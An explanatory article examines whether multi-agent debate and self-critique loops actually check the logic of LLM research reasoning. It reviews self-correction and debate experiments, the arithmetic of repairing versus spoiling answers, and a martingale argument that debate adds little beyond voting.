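# Whether multi-agent debate and self-critique check the logic of AI research reasoning

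## How these systems work and what it means to check an argument

Multi-agent debate and self-critique are methods for improving the output of a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text. The model runs several times on the same task, and later runs comment on the output of earlier ones. Much of the early work, from 2023 on, used arithmetic and quiz questions, which have known answers. Research systems now apply the same methods to hypotheses, experiments and whole papers. The hope is that later runs will catch mistakes that earlier ones missed, as a colleague often does for an author in human science. But the serious mistakes in research are often conclusions that the evidence does not support, and a second run can greatly improve a text without finding such a mistake.

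### The parts of a loop

Most of these systems combine the same few parts. A generator writes a draft, which may be an answer, a proof or a paper. A critic writes objections to it. A judge scores the draft or chooses between rival drafts. In a revision step, a model rewrites the draft using the objections. A stopping rule ends the process after a fixed number of rounds, at a time limit, or once the participants agree. The same model can fill every role under different instructions. An agent is a model call with a role and instructions, and sometimes tools. The scaffold is the code and prompts around the agents.

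In a self-critique loop, one model drafts an answer, criticises it and revises it. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, define a version with two roles. A reasoner writes a first solution. A reviser then writes feedback on it and produces a second solution from the task, the first solution and the feedback.

In the form of debate that Du and colleagues popularized in 2023, several agents answer independently, read one another's answers, and answer again. Li and colleagues end their version by keeping the most frequent answer from the last round. They also define an adversarial form, in which one agent defends a solution, another attacks it, and a judge reads the whole transcript and decides. Majority voting is a related method that takes less compute. It samples several independent answers and keeps the most common one, with no exchange of arguments.

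Li and colleagues fit these procedures into one scheme. Message number $k$ is

$$m_k = g_k(x, m_{<k}),$$

where $x$ is the task, $m_{<k}$ stands for the earlier messages, and $g_k$ fixes which agent speaks and what it gets to read. The output is $y = h(x, m_{1:K})$, some function of the task and all $K$ messages. Nothing in the scheme obliges $h$ to act on an objection. An aggregator that counts final answers does not weigh the arguments behind them at all, and a reviser is a model with some feedback in its input, which it may or may not follow.

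The third arrangement, a reviewer loop, imitates journal review. A reviewer agent reads a draft or progress report and sends it back with comments. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), a system for analysing scientific datasets, the reviewer criticises the novelty, rigour and direction of the work so far, and a director agent uses the critique to shape its next query. A separate component writes new reviewer instructions for each run, so an epidemiology task can get a reviewer that emphasises causal rigour. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a system that uses a different model for each of three roles. The research agent, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, sends its five best candidate questions to a critic, GPT-6 Astra, and decides which points of the critique to adopt. Later, a reviewer built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reads the first full draft. The research agent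 then has two hours to respond and submit, whether or not its changes would satisfy the reviewer.

There are now many of these systems. Motger, Oriol and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies*, found 141 studies of debate alone: 14 from 2023, 57 from 2024 and 70 from 2025, which their search covered only to July. They count an exchange as debate only if two or more agents can put opposing arguments over several rounds, which rules out self-reflection and one-way feedback. Of the 151 designs in those studies, 38.4% include a judge and 6.0% include a verifier, an agent whose specific job is to check statements for correctness. All the agents in a debate run on the same base model in 81.5% of the designs. Majority vote is the most common rule for settling the outcome, used in 46.4% of the 97 designs that have an explicit rule.

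Surveys classify research agents by their feedback loops and by what checks their results. *Agon* (2026) draws on a survey that classifies 56 systems by their number of feedback loops; most of the end-to-end paper-writing systems it discusses have one. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, audited 21 systems and found that 15 rely on internal signals for validation, such as self-review, models of the same family or benchmark scores. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, coded 24 runnable systems, nine of which feed results back into the next step. An outside measurement determines what happens next in only one of those nine, a materials-science platform that predates LLM agents.

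### Claims, links and one small example

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. An empirical paper contains layers of these arguments. Measured results support conclusions, and the conclusions jointly support a finding, which is the paper's claimed contribution. *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers* (Dycke and Gurevych, 2025) bases its formal model of a sound paper on this hierarchy. An argument graph shows each claim as a point and each relation of support as an arrow, called a support link.

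In an invented paper about teaching arithmetic to a small language model, researchers train one model on exercises sorted from easy to hard and another on the same exercises in random order. They test both on problems of the length they trained on. They then train a fresh pair in the same way and test it on longer problems. According to the methods section, every model trains for 10,000 steps.

| Label | Claim | Rests on |
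|---|---|---|
| Result 1 | On 1,000 problems of familiar length, the sorted model gets 72% right and the shuffled model 64%. | First experiment |
| Result 2 | On 1,000 longer problems, the sorted model gets 41% right and the shuffled model 30%. | Second experiment |
| Conclusion 1 | Sorting the exercises raises accuracy on problems of familiar length. | Result 1 |
| Conclusion 2 | Sorting the exercises raises accuracy on longer problems. | Result 2 |
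| Finding | Sorting the exercises raises accuracy on both familiar and longer problems. | Conclusions 1 and 2 together |

The links in this graph differ in strength. The step from the two conclusions to the finding is deductively valid, meaning that if both conclusions are true, the finding must be true. The step from Result 1 to Conclusion 1 is weaker. The eight-point gap is nearly four times the sampling error of a test this size (about two points), so it is probably not due to luck in the choice of problems. But another pair of training runs, from different random starting values, might still give the opposite result. Philosophers call such reasoning defeasible, because the premises give good reason to believe the conclusion but further information can take that reason away. Nearly every step from data to conclusion in empirical research is defeasible, so a checker that accepts only deductive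 steps would reject most scientific arguments.

We can introduce a fault into the paper in two ways. In one copy, the paper reports that the shuffled model scored 64% in the first experiment, but the training logs record 74%. This fault is in a claim: Result 1 is false, and anyone who compares it with the logs will see that. In the other copy, every number is accurate, but according to the methods section, the sorted model in the second experiment was trained for 20,000 steps and the model it was compared with for 10,000. Result 2 still accurately reports the two models' scores, but it is no longer a good reason for Conclusion 2, since the extra training could explain the whole gap. This fault is in the link between the result and the conclusion, and to find it a reader has to consider both of them together with the methods.

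The philosopher John Pollock named the two ways of attacking such an inference. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, while an undercutting defeater attacks the connection between reason and conclusion, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* explains. *Justification and Defeat* illustrates undercutting with an object that looks red under red light. The lighting makes the object's appearance weak evidence that it is red, but gives no reason to think it is some other colour. The 20,000 steps are also an undercutting defeater. Sorting may well help on longer problems, but this experiment gives no good reason to think so.

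The authors have to drop Conclusion 2 or restate it as a conjecture. They can keep only the half of the finding about familiar problems, because the whole finding needs both conclusions. Both results and Conclusion 1 stay as they are. This follows a general rule in Pollock's theory, which Koons (2025) sets out in *Supplement to Defeasible Reasoning*. If a claim rests directly on another claim that is defeated outright, it is defeated outright too. "Defeated" here means no longer justified, so a defeated claim may still be true.

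How much losing a premise damages an argument depends on how the premises combine. The finding is a linked argument, in which every premise is necessary. In a convergent argument, each premise is a separate reason that an opponent has to address individually (ICAR, *Linked Argumentation*). If the claim had been only that sorting helps on some kind of arithmetic, Result 1 could still support it without Result 2. The two structures are hard to tell apart in real prose. In *Identifying Linked and Convergent Argument Structures*, Yu and Zenker (2022) review tests that revise the premises and check how the argument's strength changes, and they call the problem unsolved. Any system that turns a paper into a graph still has to decide how the premises combine.

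Many critical comments on the damaged paper would miss the fault. A reviewer might say that the study covers only one size of model, that it needs more baselines and several training runs, that its discussion of earlier work is thin, or that its abstract oversells. A good referee might make all of these comments, but they apply equally to the undamaged paper, so they are not evidence that the reviewer noticed the fault. Even the comment "the second experiment lacks rigour" gives the right location without the reason. A reviewer who found the fault would say that the sorted model trained for twice as long, so Result 2 cannot show that sorting caused the gain.

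### Three questions for any checking loop

A checker of arguments should rate a paper lower when a link in its argument is broken, and give it the same rating when only the wording changes. We can test this with two edited copies of the example paper. The first has 20,000 in place of 10,000, which is a planted fault, an error put there on purpose. The second says the same thing as the original in different words. If the checker marks down neither copy, it missed the fault. If it marks down both, it may be reacting to style or to the presence of an edit. Collecting objections to a single version, however severe, cannot separate these cases.

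*Does a valid criticism change the claims that depend on the faulty one?* Suppose the critic notices the 20,000 steps, but the reviser only adds a sentence about unequal training to the limitations and leaves Conclusion 2 and the abstract unchanged. The critic has found the error, but the argument still depends on it. Evidence from single models shows why finding an error and revising the claims that depend on it should be measured separately. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines what happens when a model corrects a step in its own written reasoning. Correction raised the share of correct steps from 64% to 84%, but the model used only 20% of the corrected steps to derive a correct final answer, compared with 5% of the original versions. The other 80% did not contribute to a correct answer, either because the model went on without them or because something else went wrong.

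Interpreting a checker's pass requires knowing which kinds of error it excludes and how often the checker rejects correct work. A program that compares every number in the text with the tables would correctly pass the paper with the 20,000 steps, because the numbers match. This is an exact check, a test whose verdict follows from stated rules, and its pass excludes only mismatches between the text and the tables. A model judge, a model that scores or ranks text, is meant to cover more kinds of error, but nobody can know which ones its pass excludes until someone has measured its performance on known faults.

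False alarms, meaning objections to something correct, matter as much as missed faults, because a critic that objects to everything catches every fault. Suppose ten of 100 papers have a broken link in their reasoning. A critic finds eight of the ten but also raises false alarms on 27 of the 90 sound papers. It has caught 80% of the faults, but only eight of its 35 objections are right. Revising the papers to satisfy every objection would repair eight and weaken 27 sound ones.

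### Why better output does not answer them

Most experiments on these loops measure how often the final answer is right, or how highly a judge scores the final text, rather than whether the reasoning is valid. Bad reasoning can still reach a right answer. If someone reran the second experiment with equal training and found that sorting does help on longer problems, Conclusion 2 would be true even though the paper gave no good reason to believe it. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) therefore calls a line of reasoning valid only if each step is correct by the rules of its field and the steps are consistent with one another and with the conclusion. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tests answers and reasoning separately on logic problems. It uses a theorem prover, a program that derives consequences by fixed rules, to check the answer, each step, and whether the correct steps together contain a complete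 path to the conclusion. A chain of true steps with a gap in the middle fails only the last of these checks.

Accuracy can also rise for reasons unrelated to criticism. A debate samples more answers than a single run, and majority voting over extra samples improves accuracy somewhat even when the models exchange no arguments. Ding and colleagues report that some published gains of multi-agent systems disappear once the comparison equalizes budgets or accounts for random variation.

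Quality scores have a different weakness. Dycke and Gurevych treat a paper's soundness and its persuasiveness as independent properties, and a revision can easily improve only the second. A smoother introduction, a paragraph of caveats and two more citations may well raise the damaged arithmetic paper's score, even though the sorted model still gets its extra 10,000 steps. Ding and colleagues describe the same risk for a system that writes a paper, scores it with a judge from its own model family and revises it to raise the score. Such a system can improve the surface features that the judge responds to without changing the underlying result.

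In *From Diagnosis to Redesign*, Khatri, Cusimano and colleagues (2026) unusually examined both the output and the argument. They built a debate system for grading school essays on a six-point scale, with separate agents to propose a score, give the grounds, justify the step from grounds to score, object, and judge. In the first version, debates that ended in a wrong score had longer runs of proposal, challenge and response, and referred less to the grading criteria. The team rewrote the prompts to require agents to refer to the criteria, and exact agreement with human graders rose from 27.78% to 40.28% of 72 essays. They insist that this gain alone would not have shown that the reasoning had changed, so they also coded the new debates and found that the reasoning had moved towards the pattern of the earlier successes. But 43 of the 72 scores were still wrong, and the debates that produced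 them were now nearly indistinguishable in structure from those that produced correct scores.

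## A single model criticising and revising its own work

In the simplest loop, one model produces the work, criticises it and revises it. Madaan and his co-authors described the version that much of the later argument is about. Their results on mathematics already point to the main difficulty, which is that a model has to recognise its errors before it can fix them.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

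*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) uses three prompts and no training. The first contains a few worked examples and a request for a draft. The second gives the same model the task and the draft and requests feedback, with examples of feedback that identifies a particular phrase and names a change that would improve it. The third contains the task, all the drafts and feedback so far, and a request for a new draft. The scaffold repeats the last two steps up to four times, or until the feedback contains a signal to stop, and outputs the latest draft. The model generates everything in the loop except the examples in the prompts.

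Madaan and colleagues found large gains on writing tasks when models revised their own work. Judges preferred GPT-4's revised dialogue responses 74.6% of the time and the originals 25.4%. On a task that required a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, GPT-4's score rose from 15.0 to 45.0. Scores on school mathematics barely changed. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback, which for ChatGPT was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. About a quarter of ChatGPT's first answers were wrong, so most of the wrong answers must have received this feedback too. When an outside source indicated whether the current answer was wrong, the gain on mathematics grew to more than five points.

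*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) builds that kind of signal into the loop. One model, the actor, attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. In a separate call, a model reads the attempt and the score and writes a note on what went wrong. The actor then tries again with its most recent notes, usually one to three, in its input.

The evaluator can take different forms. For household tasks in a text simulation, it was a rule that flagged an attempt if the agent kept repeating an action and getting the same response, or took more than 30 actions. With this rule, the agent completed 130 of 134 tasks over a series of trials. For programming, the system ran tests that the model had written. It scored 91% on a standard set of Python problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several documents, the evaluator compared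 the answer with the correct one.

A failed test can give the model information it did not have when it wrote the draft. But a test only covers what its author thought to check, and a model that has misread a task may repeat the mistake in the tests it writes. In the damaged arithmetic paper from the previous section, a test would catch the extra training only if it compared the number of training steps.

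### The arithmetic of revision

Revision can repair wrong answers and it can also spoil right ones. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the chance that revision repairs a wrong answer, and $b$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The share right afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-b) + (1-a)f.$$

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right, then revises its answers, correcting six of the 30 wrong ones and making seven of the 70 right ones wrong. Its accuracy falls from 0.70 to 0.69, even though it is twice as likely to correct a wrong answer (20%) as to change a right one to a wrong one (10%).

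Accuracy rises only if the repairs outnumber the losses, that is, if $(1-a)f > ab$, or

$$f > \frac{a}{1-a}\,b.$$

At 70% accuracy and $b = 0.10$, the repair rate has to exceed 23.3%. With the original rates of 20% and 10%, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 55%, and one that starts at 90% would fall to 83%. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the multiplier $a/(1-a)$ is 3 at 75% accuracy and 19 at 95%. So at 95%, a model that spoils more than one in 19 of its right answers loses accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) also concludes that, for a model that is usually right, a small rate of harm can cancel a much larger rate of recovery.

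The net change in accuracy combines the wrong answers a model corrects with the right answers it spoils. Reitich gave Llama 3.2 a worked solution by another model, Mistral, for each of 500 arithmetic problems, and had it solve them again. Llama corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but spoiled 114 of its 419 right ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. When Reitich reversed the roles, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and spoiled 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. The rates at which a model corrects and spoils answers are therefore specific to the procedure and the problems, and both change with the input.

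The same two rates limit what further rounds can achieve. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) shows that, if the rates stay fixed and the model sees only its latest answer each time, the probability of answering a single question correctly converges to $f/(f+b)$, wherever it started. With the rates above, the limit is two thirds, so a starting probability of 70% falls towards 67%, while one of 50% rises towards it. Across a set of questions, the repair rate probably falls as well, because the errors that survive one round tend to be the harder ones.

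### How the correct answer got into the loop

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, tested revision on the datasets where earlier papers had reported large gains. Each model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. In one version, which followed the earlier papers, the scaffold compared each answer with the correct one and stopped as soon as they matched. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K, which contains school word problems, and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

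Stopping at the correct answer sets $b$ to zero because no right answer is ever revised, so accuracy can only rise, by $(1-a)f$. On multiple-choice questions, telling the model that its first choice was wrong also leaves it fewer options to guess from. Without access to the correct answers, the same model ended at 74.7% on the word problems. On CommonSenseQA it fell to 38.1% after one round and was at 41.8% after two. On the word problems, GPT-4 fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0%, and Llama 2 fell from 62.0% to 36.5%. Huang and colleagues also tried other wordings of the request for a review. With the best one, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on the word problems fell by only half a point, but none of the wordings raised accuracy on those problems.

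GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 word problems correctly at first and 183 after one round of revision. Reitich shows that these totals are consistent with any repair rate. GPT-4 may have repaired none of its nine errors and spoiled eight right answers, or repaired all nine and spoiled 17. When the scaffold could consult the correct answers, GPT-4 finished with 195, so it must have repaired exactly four errors. If it also repaired four without that help, it would break even by spoiling four of its 191 right answers, about 2%, and spoiling any more would lower its accuracy.

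A model can get from a wrong answer to a right one without finding its mistake. In an example that Huang and colleagues class as successful, Christina has invited 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest, because a quarter of the guests will not come. GPT-3.5 first subtracted the absent quarter and then multiplied by 0.75, so it counted the absences twice and got nine bags. When it reviewed its answer, it called the figure of 0.75 bags per invited guest a mistake, although the problem states it. Its second answer was the correct 12 bags, three quarters of 16, probably because it did the sum again. Scoring only final answers does not distinguish this from a case where the model found its mistake.

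The other inflated gains came from weak first prompts. In one task, the answer had to include all the given concepts, but the first prompt in *Self-Refine* did not clearly say so, and the feedback step then added the requirement. When Huang and colleagues put it in the first prompt, a single answer covered 81.8% of the concepts without revision, compared with 67.0% for ChatGPT after revision in the original paper. Revising the better answer lowered its coverage to 75.1%.

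Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, checked the wider literature for these two problems. They found no earlier work showing that a prompted model could correct itself on general tasks, once they excluded experiments with access to the correct answer, such as *Reflexion*'s question-answering test, and experiments with a handicapped first draft, such as *Self-Refine*. They also concluded that feedback is the bottleneck, because models can usually improve an answer when given reliable feedback but have trouble producing it for their own work.

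Self-correction does work when the model can divide checking into pieces that are easier than the original task. If asked to name politicians born in New York, for example, it can check each name separately. Some parts of a research paper, such as the reference list, can be checked this way, but checking claims one at a time would miss a broken link between them. Kamoi and colleagues also found that self-correction works with reliable outside feedback, such as a program's output, and after large-scale fine-tuning, which is further training on examples of the task. Many of the fine-tuning studies used more than 100,000 examples to train the feedback step. It would be hard to collect that much expert criticism of research arguments.

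### Ten agents revising alone, debating, or reading noise

A more recent experiment did find large gains from revision. Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, ran teams of ten copies of one model for three rounds. In the first round, every agent answered alone. What the agents read in the next two rounds depended on the condition:

- In debate, each agent got its own previous answer and the answers and reasoning of the nine others.
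- In the noise condition, it got reasoning about unrelated problems from the same dataset.
- In isolated self-correction, it got its own previous answer and the same kind of revision prompt, with nothing from other agents.

In all three conditions, the team's answer was the most common one after the last round. The models were Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are small by current standards, with seven or eight billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). GSM-Hard consists of school word problems with the usual numbers replaced by large, awkward ones. MMLU-Hard has multiple-choice questions on college physics, college mathematics, formal logic, econometrics and accounting. Qwen was tested on 1,017 GSM-Hard problems, and every other combination of model and benchmark used 100, with three runs of each.

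| Dataset and model | One answer | One long answer | Debate | Noise | Revising alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen | 25.6% | 43.5% | 58.8% | 63.2% | 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral | 24.7% | 18.7% | 20.7% | 31.3% | 48.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama | 19.7% | 40.0% | 39.3% | 40.3% | 41.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen | 57.3% | 66.7% | 60.7% | 65.0% | 66.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral | 53.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
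| MMLU-Hard, Llama | 46.0% | 46.7% | 45.0% | 43.7% | 47.7% |

Most of the multi-round results beat the single answer, except Ministral's debate result on GSM-Hard and Llama's debate and noise results on MMLU-Hard. But the "one answer" column comes from one agent, while the last three columns come from ten agents voting. Majority voting raises accuracy by itself, so the raw gains combine its effect with that of revision.

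The first-round results help separate the two. For Qwen on GSM-Hard, at least one of the ten first answers was right on only 39.7% of the problems, so no vote over those answers could have scored higher. After three rounds of isolated revision, Qwen reached 61.0%. Ministral scored 27.7% by vote on its first answers and 48.3% on its revised ones. Revision therefore added more than 20 points in both cases, which looks like the opposite of what Huang and colleagues found.

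The first prompt is probably part of the explanation again. It limited the agents to concise answers of at most four lines, which leaves little room for long multiplication with awkward numbers. Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave a single agent ten times the output budget and instructions to work carefully and verify (the "one long answer" column). For Llama on GSM-Hard and Qwen on MMLU-Hard, one long answer did about as well as three rounds by ten agents, with a small fraction of the computation. The first prompt does not explain everything, because Qwen's long answer on GSM-Hard scored well below its revised one, and Ministral's scored below its short one.

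The noise condition tests whether the content of the other agents' arguments matters by replacing them with reasoning about unrelated problems. If agents gained by weighing one another's reasoning, debate should have beaten noise. It did so in only one of six comparisons, by 1.3 points, and Qwen did significantly better with noise on GSM-Hard. The noise was coherent arithmetic and may have included useful patterns, which would make it harder for debate to beat. Still, most of the gain seems to come from attempting the problem again. Irrelevant text can also hurt, since Ministral did far better on GSM-Hard with nothing extra to read.

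The two rates were very unfavourable for Ministral, which scored 20.7% in debate on GSM-Hard. After reading the other agents' responses, an agent with the right answer abandoned it 70.0% of the time, and an agent with a wrong answer corrected it 10.7% of the time. At those rates, $f/(f+b)$ predicts that accuracy will settle near 13%, close to the individual agents' final accuracy of 14.4%. In 96 of the 100 cases where isolated revision succeeded and debate failed, at least one agent had the right answer in the first round.

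Bertalanič and Fortuna blame much of debate's weakness on conformity, and report that Qwen agents matched their peers' most common answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. But an average of 87.2% of the agents in a team already agreed before reading each other's answers, which weakens this evidence. The GSM-Hard results are better evidence, because agreement among Qwen agents rose from 58.4% to 83.5% in debate but only to 73.0% when they revised alone, and accuracy was lower in debate. Qwen also used 18,240 tokens (the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per problem in debate, compared with 5,396 in isolated revision. For Llama, the accuracy differences between debate and isolated revision were not statistically significant.

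### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models learn to write out long working before they answer, often including checks and second attempts, so an extra round of revision may add less. Bertalanič and Fortuna tested one such model, Qwen3-8B-think, on 100 problems from each dataset. Two further rounds of isolated revision barely improved on a vote over ten first answers, raising the score from 73.0% to 73.6% on GSM-Hard and from 86.0% to 87.0% on MMLU-Hard. In the debates, the model was far more stable than the others, with agents changing at most 6.1% of their answers in any round.

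*Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) separates knowing that an answer is wrong from knowing how to fix it. Five models received only a signal of whether their first answer was right, and could then confirm or reconsider it. Compared with unaided reflection, the signal raised accuracy by 7.4 points for GPT-4o but by only 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model. Much of the gain, especially for the weaker models, came from keeping right answers. All five models kept between 97% and 99.9% of them, which puts $b$ close to zero. The effect on $f$ varied from model to model. In separate tests with up to five passes, revisions after the first produced almost nothing new.

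A small model may fail to find its error even when given the correct answer. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) supplies the answer because a model that cannot locate a mistake with it is unlikely to do so without it. Among the small models it tests, including reasoning models, longer self-correction tends to go with lower accuracy. This is not good evidence that cutting the text would help, since hard problems may well cause both the length and the errors. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) argues that self-correction may work differently from task to task.

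Qwen3-8B-think scored 90.0% on MMLU-Hard with debate, three points more than with isolated revision. That is a small difference on 100 questions, and on GSM-Hard the model scored slightly lower with debate.

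## Several models debating an answer

When two models give different answers to a question with one right answer, at least one has made a mistake. A single model rereading its own work has no conflicting answer to reveal an error. Supporters of debate hope that models that disagree will examine the reasoning behind each answer and agree on the better-argued one.

### The protocols of 2023

In the protocol of Du and colleagues, each agent first answers the question independently and gives its reasoning. The agents are usually copies of one model, so their first answers differ only because a model chooses its words partly at random. In the first debate round, the scaffold shows each agent its own response and those of the others, with instructions to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice", examine all the solutions and give an updated answer. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) adapt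 this prompt for their own experiments in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*. If the responses are too long for the model's input, an extra call summarises them. The agents write simultaneously, so none sees a reply from the current round. A second round repeats the exchange with the new responses, and the scaffold then takes the most common final answer. Three agents and two debate rounds need nine model calls.

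This protocol doesn't require agents to defend a side or answer particular objections, so an agent that copies another's answer has followed the instructions about as well as one that finds the mistake in it.

Liang and colleagues (2023) gave the agents opposing roles. One agent argues for an answer, another argues against it, and a judge decides when to stop and chooses the final answer. They argue that a model reflecting alone tends to keep its first view even when it is wrong, and that an opponent told to disagree brings in alternatives. But the opponent also has to disagree when the first answer is right. *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tested the method with four models on nine benchmarks. The method corrected many wrong answers but also changed many right answers to wrong ones. It was not significantly better than a single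 agent told to think step by step in any of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. With GPT-4o-mini on MATH, a set of competition problems, it scored 51.9%, compared with 72.9% for the single agent.

### What a vote achieves without any debate

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) separate the effect of debate from that of voting. They have five agents answer a question and take the most common answer. They then let the agents debate for two, three or five rounds before taking the most common final answer. Any difference between the two results comes from the debate.

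Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one 60% of the time. The majority of five independent answers will be right 68% of the time, and with more answers the figure approaches 100%. If the model usually picks the wrong answer, adding votes makes the majority less likely to be right. Voting therefore raises a test score on questions where the model gives the right answer more often than any single wrong one.

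Choi and colleagues used seven sets of questions, which covered arithmetic, school word problems (GSM8K), medicine, formal logic, completing everyday descriptions, common sense, and judging which of two replies people preferred. With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent scored 72.05% on average and voting scored 76.91%. With Llama-3.1-8B, a single agent scored 62.03% and voting scored 72.42%. The table gives the averages for three forms of debate.

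| Form of debate | Qwen, 2 rounds | Qwen, 3 rounds | Qwen, 5 rounds | Llama, 2 rounds | Llama, 3 rounds | Llama, 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent reads all the others | 73.77% | 71.12% | 70.50% | 69.29% | 67.88% | 67.61% |
| Each agent reads only some others | 73.30% | 72.18% | 71.60% | 69.90% | 67.91% | 67.52% |
| A central agent combines the responses | 65.51% | 66.09% | 66.72% | 60.94% | 60.53% | 56.70% |

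Voting beat all 18 debates, although it needs only five model calls and a two-round debate among five agents needs 15. In Choi and colleagues' averages, only three of the nine debates with Qwen outperformed a single agent, so the Qwen results don't support their claim that debate consistently does so.

The gap between voting and debate varies widely by kind of task, which the averages don't show. For Qwen, nearly all of voting's advantage comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the two-round debate with full reading scored 76%, and from the word problems, where the scores were 94.0% and 88.7%. On the other five sets, both methods averaged about 70%, and debate was slightly ahead on most of them. Llama's results are less favourable to debate, with voting ahead on five of the seven sets.

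The pattern also held with larger models. On the word problems, Qwen2.5-32B scored 94.3% with voting and between 93.7% and 94.0% in debates where every agent read all the others' responses. With GPT-4 on four of the sets, the two methods never differed by more than about 1.5 points. When Choi and colleagues gave the agents different professional roles, debate scored up to 84.2% on medicine, compared with 82.4% for voting. The roles did not help debate on the word problems, where voting led by at least four points.

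Earlier work may have found debate better partly because of the program that extracted the final answer from each response. On the word problems, Choi and colleagues first scored the responses with the extraction method of Du and colleagues, which gave 66.2% for one agent, 67.0% for voting and 75.3% for debate. When they then told every agent to state its final answer in a fixed form, the scores became 87.1%, 94.0% and 88.7%. The program had apparently failed to find many right answers and counted them as wrong, which made debate score higher than voting.

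Debate's measured advantage also depends on what it is compared with. Zhang and colleagues ran five debate methods with GPT-4o-mini on nine benchmarks, and in 34 of the 45 comparisons debate beat a single agent told only to answer. Most of this advantage disappeared when the single agent was told to think step by step. Across all four models tested, none of the five methods was significantly better than the step-by-step agent in more than 20% of the settings. With GPT-4o-mini, the protocol of Du and colleagues beat that agent on both mathematics benchmarks, by 1.3 points on the word problems and 2.5 on MATH, but did worse on six of the other seven benchmarks and tied on one. Similarly, Huang and colleagues found that a better initial prompt removed much of the apparent gain from self-correction.

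### The martingale argument

Choi and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why debate might add nothing. In their model, an agent's belief about a question works like an urn of tickets, each marked with one possible answer. The chance that the agent gives an answer is that answer's share of the tickets. (Formally, the ticket counts are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent draws probabilities for the answers from this distribution, then draws an answer using those probabilities.) After each round, the agent adds one ticket for each answer it read, including its own.

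Suppose each of five agents draws its answer from an urn with six tickets for the right answer and four for a wrong one, so each has a 60% chance of being right. Each urn then gains one ticket for each of the five answers. On average, three answers are right, so each urn holds nine right tickets out of 15, which is still 60%. If all five agents are right, the share rises to 11 out of 15, or 73%. If only one is right, it falls to 7 out of 15, or 47%. Averaged over all possible outcomes, the share stays at 60%.

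In general, let an urn hold $S$ tickets, of which a share $p$ are right, and let the agent read $n$ answers that are each right with probability $p$. The expected share afterwards is

$$\mathbb{E}[p'] = \frac{Sp + np}{S + n} = p.$$

A martingale is a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value, such as a gambler's money in a series of fair bets. More rounds of debate don't help because each round, like a fair bet, brings no expected gain.

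Debate can even make the final vote slightly less accurate. In the example, a vote over the first answers is right 68.3% of the time. After one exchange, all five agents share the same altered urn, and a vote over their new answers is right 67.5% of the time. Accuracy falls because an unlucky first round lowers the later vote's chance of being right more than a lucky one raises it.

The result requires that the answers an agent reads are, on average, as likely to be right as its own. Choi and colleagues prove that this condition holds if all the agents are identical and read everyone, if each agent reads only its own answers, or if identical agents form separate groups. The condition can fail when agents differ in ability or read only some of the others. For example, three identical agents might be arranged in a line, with each reading its own answers and those of its immediate neighbors.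 If each starts with one right and one wrong ticket, and only the first answers correctly, their chances of being right after the update are 50%, 40% and 25%. The answers the middle agent reads next, including its own, are right 38% of the time on average, so its expected belief will fall slightly. If agents of different ability all read one another, the group's pooled belief is still a martingale, provided that every agent starts with the same number of tickets.

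A more serious limitation is that every answer adds one ticket, regardless of the quality of the reasoning behind it. Debate is supposed to work because sound arguments persuade more than faulty ones, and the model leaves this out. If agents added three tickets for a sound argument and one for a faulty one, and right answers came with sound arguments more often, belief in the right answer would rise on average. The theorem therefore applies to agents that only count one another's answers, but it doesn't establish whether real agents do so.

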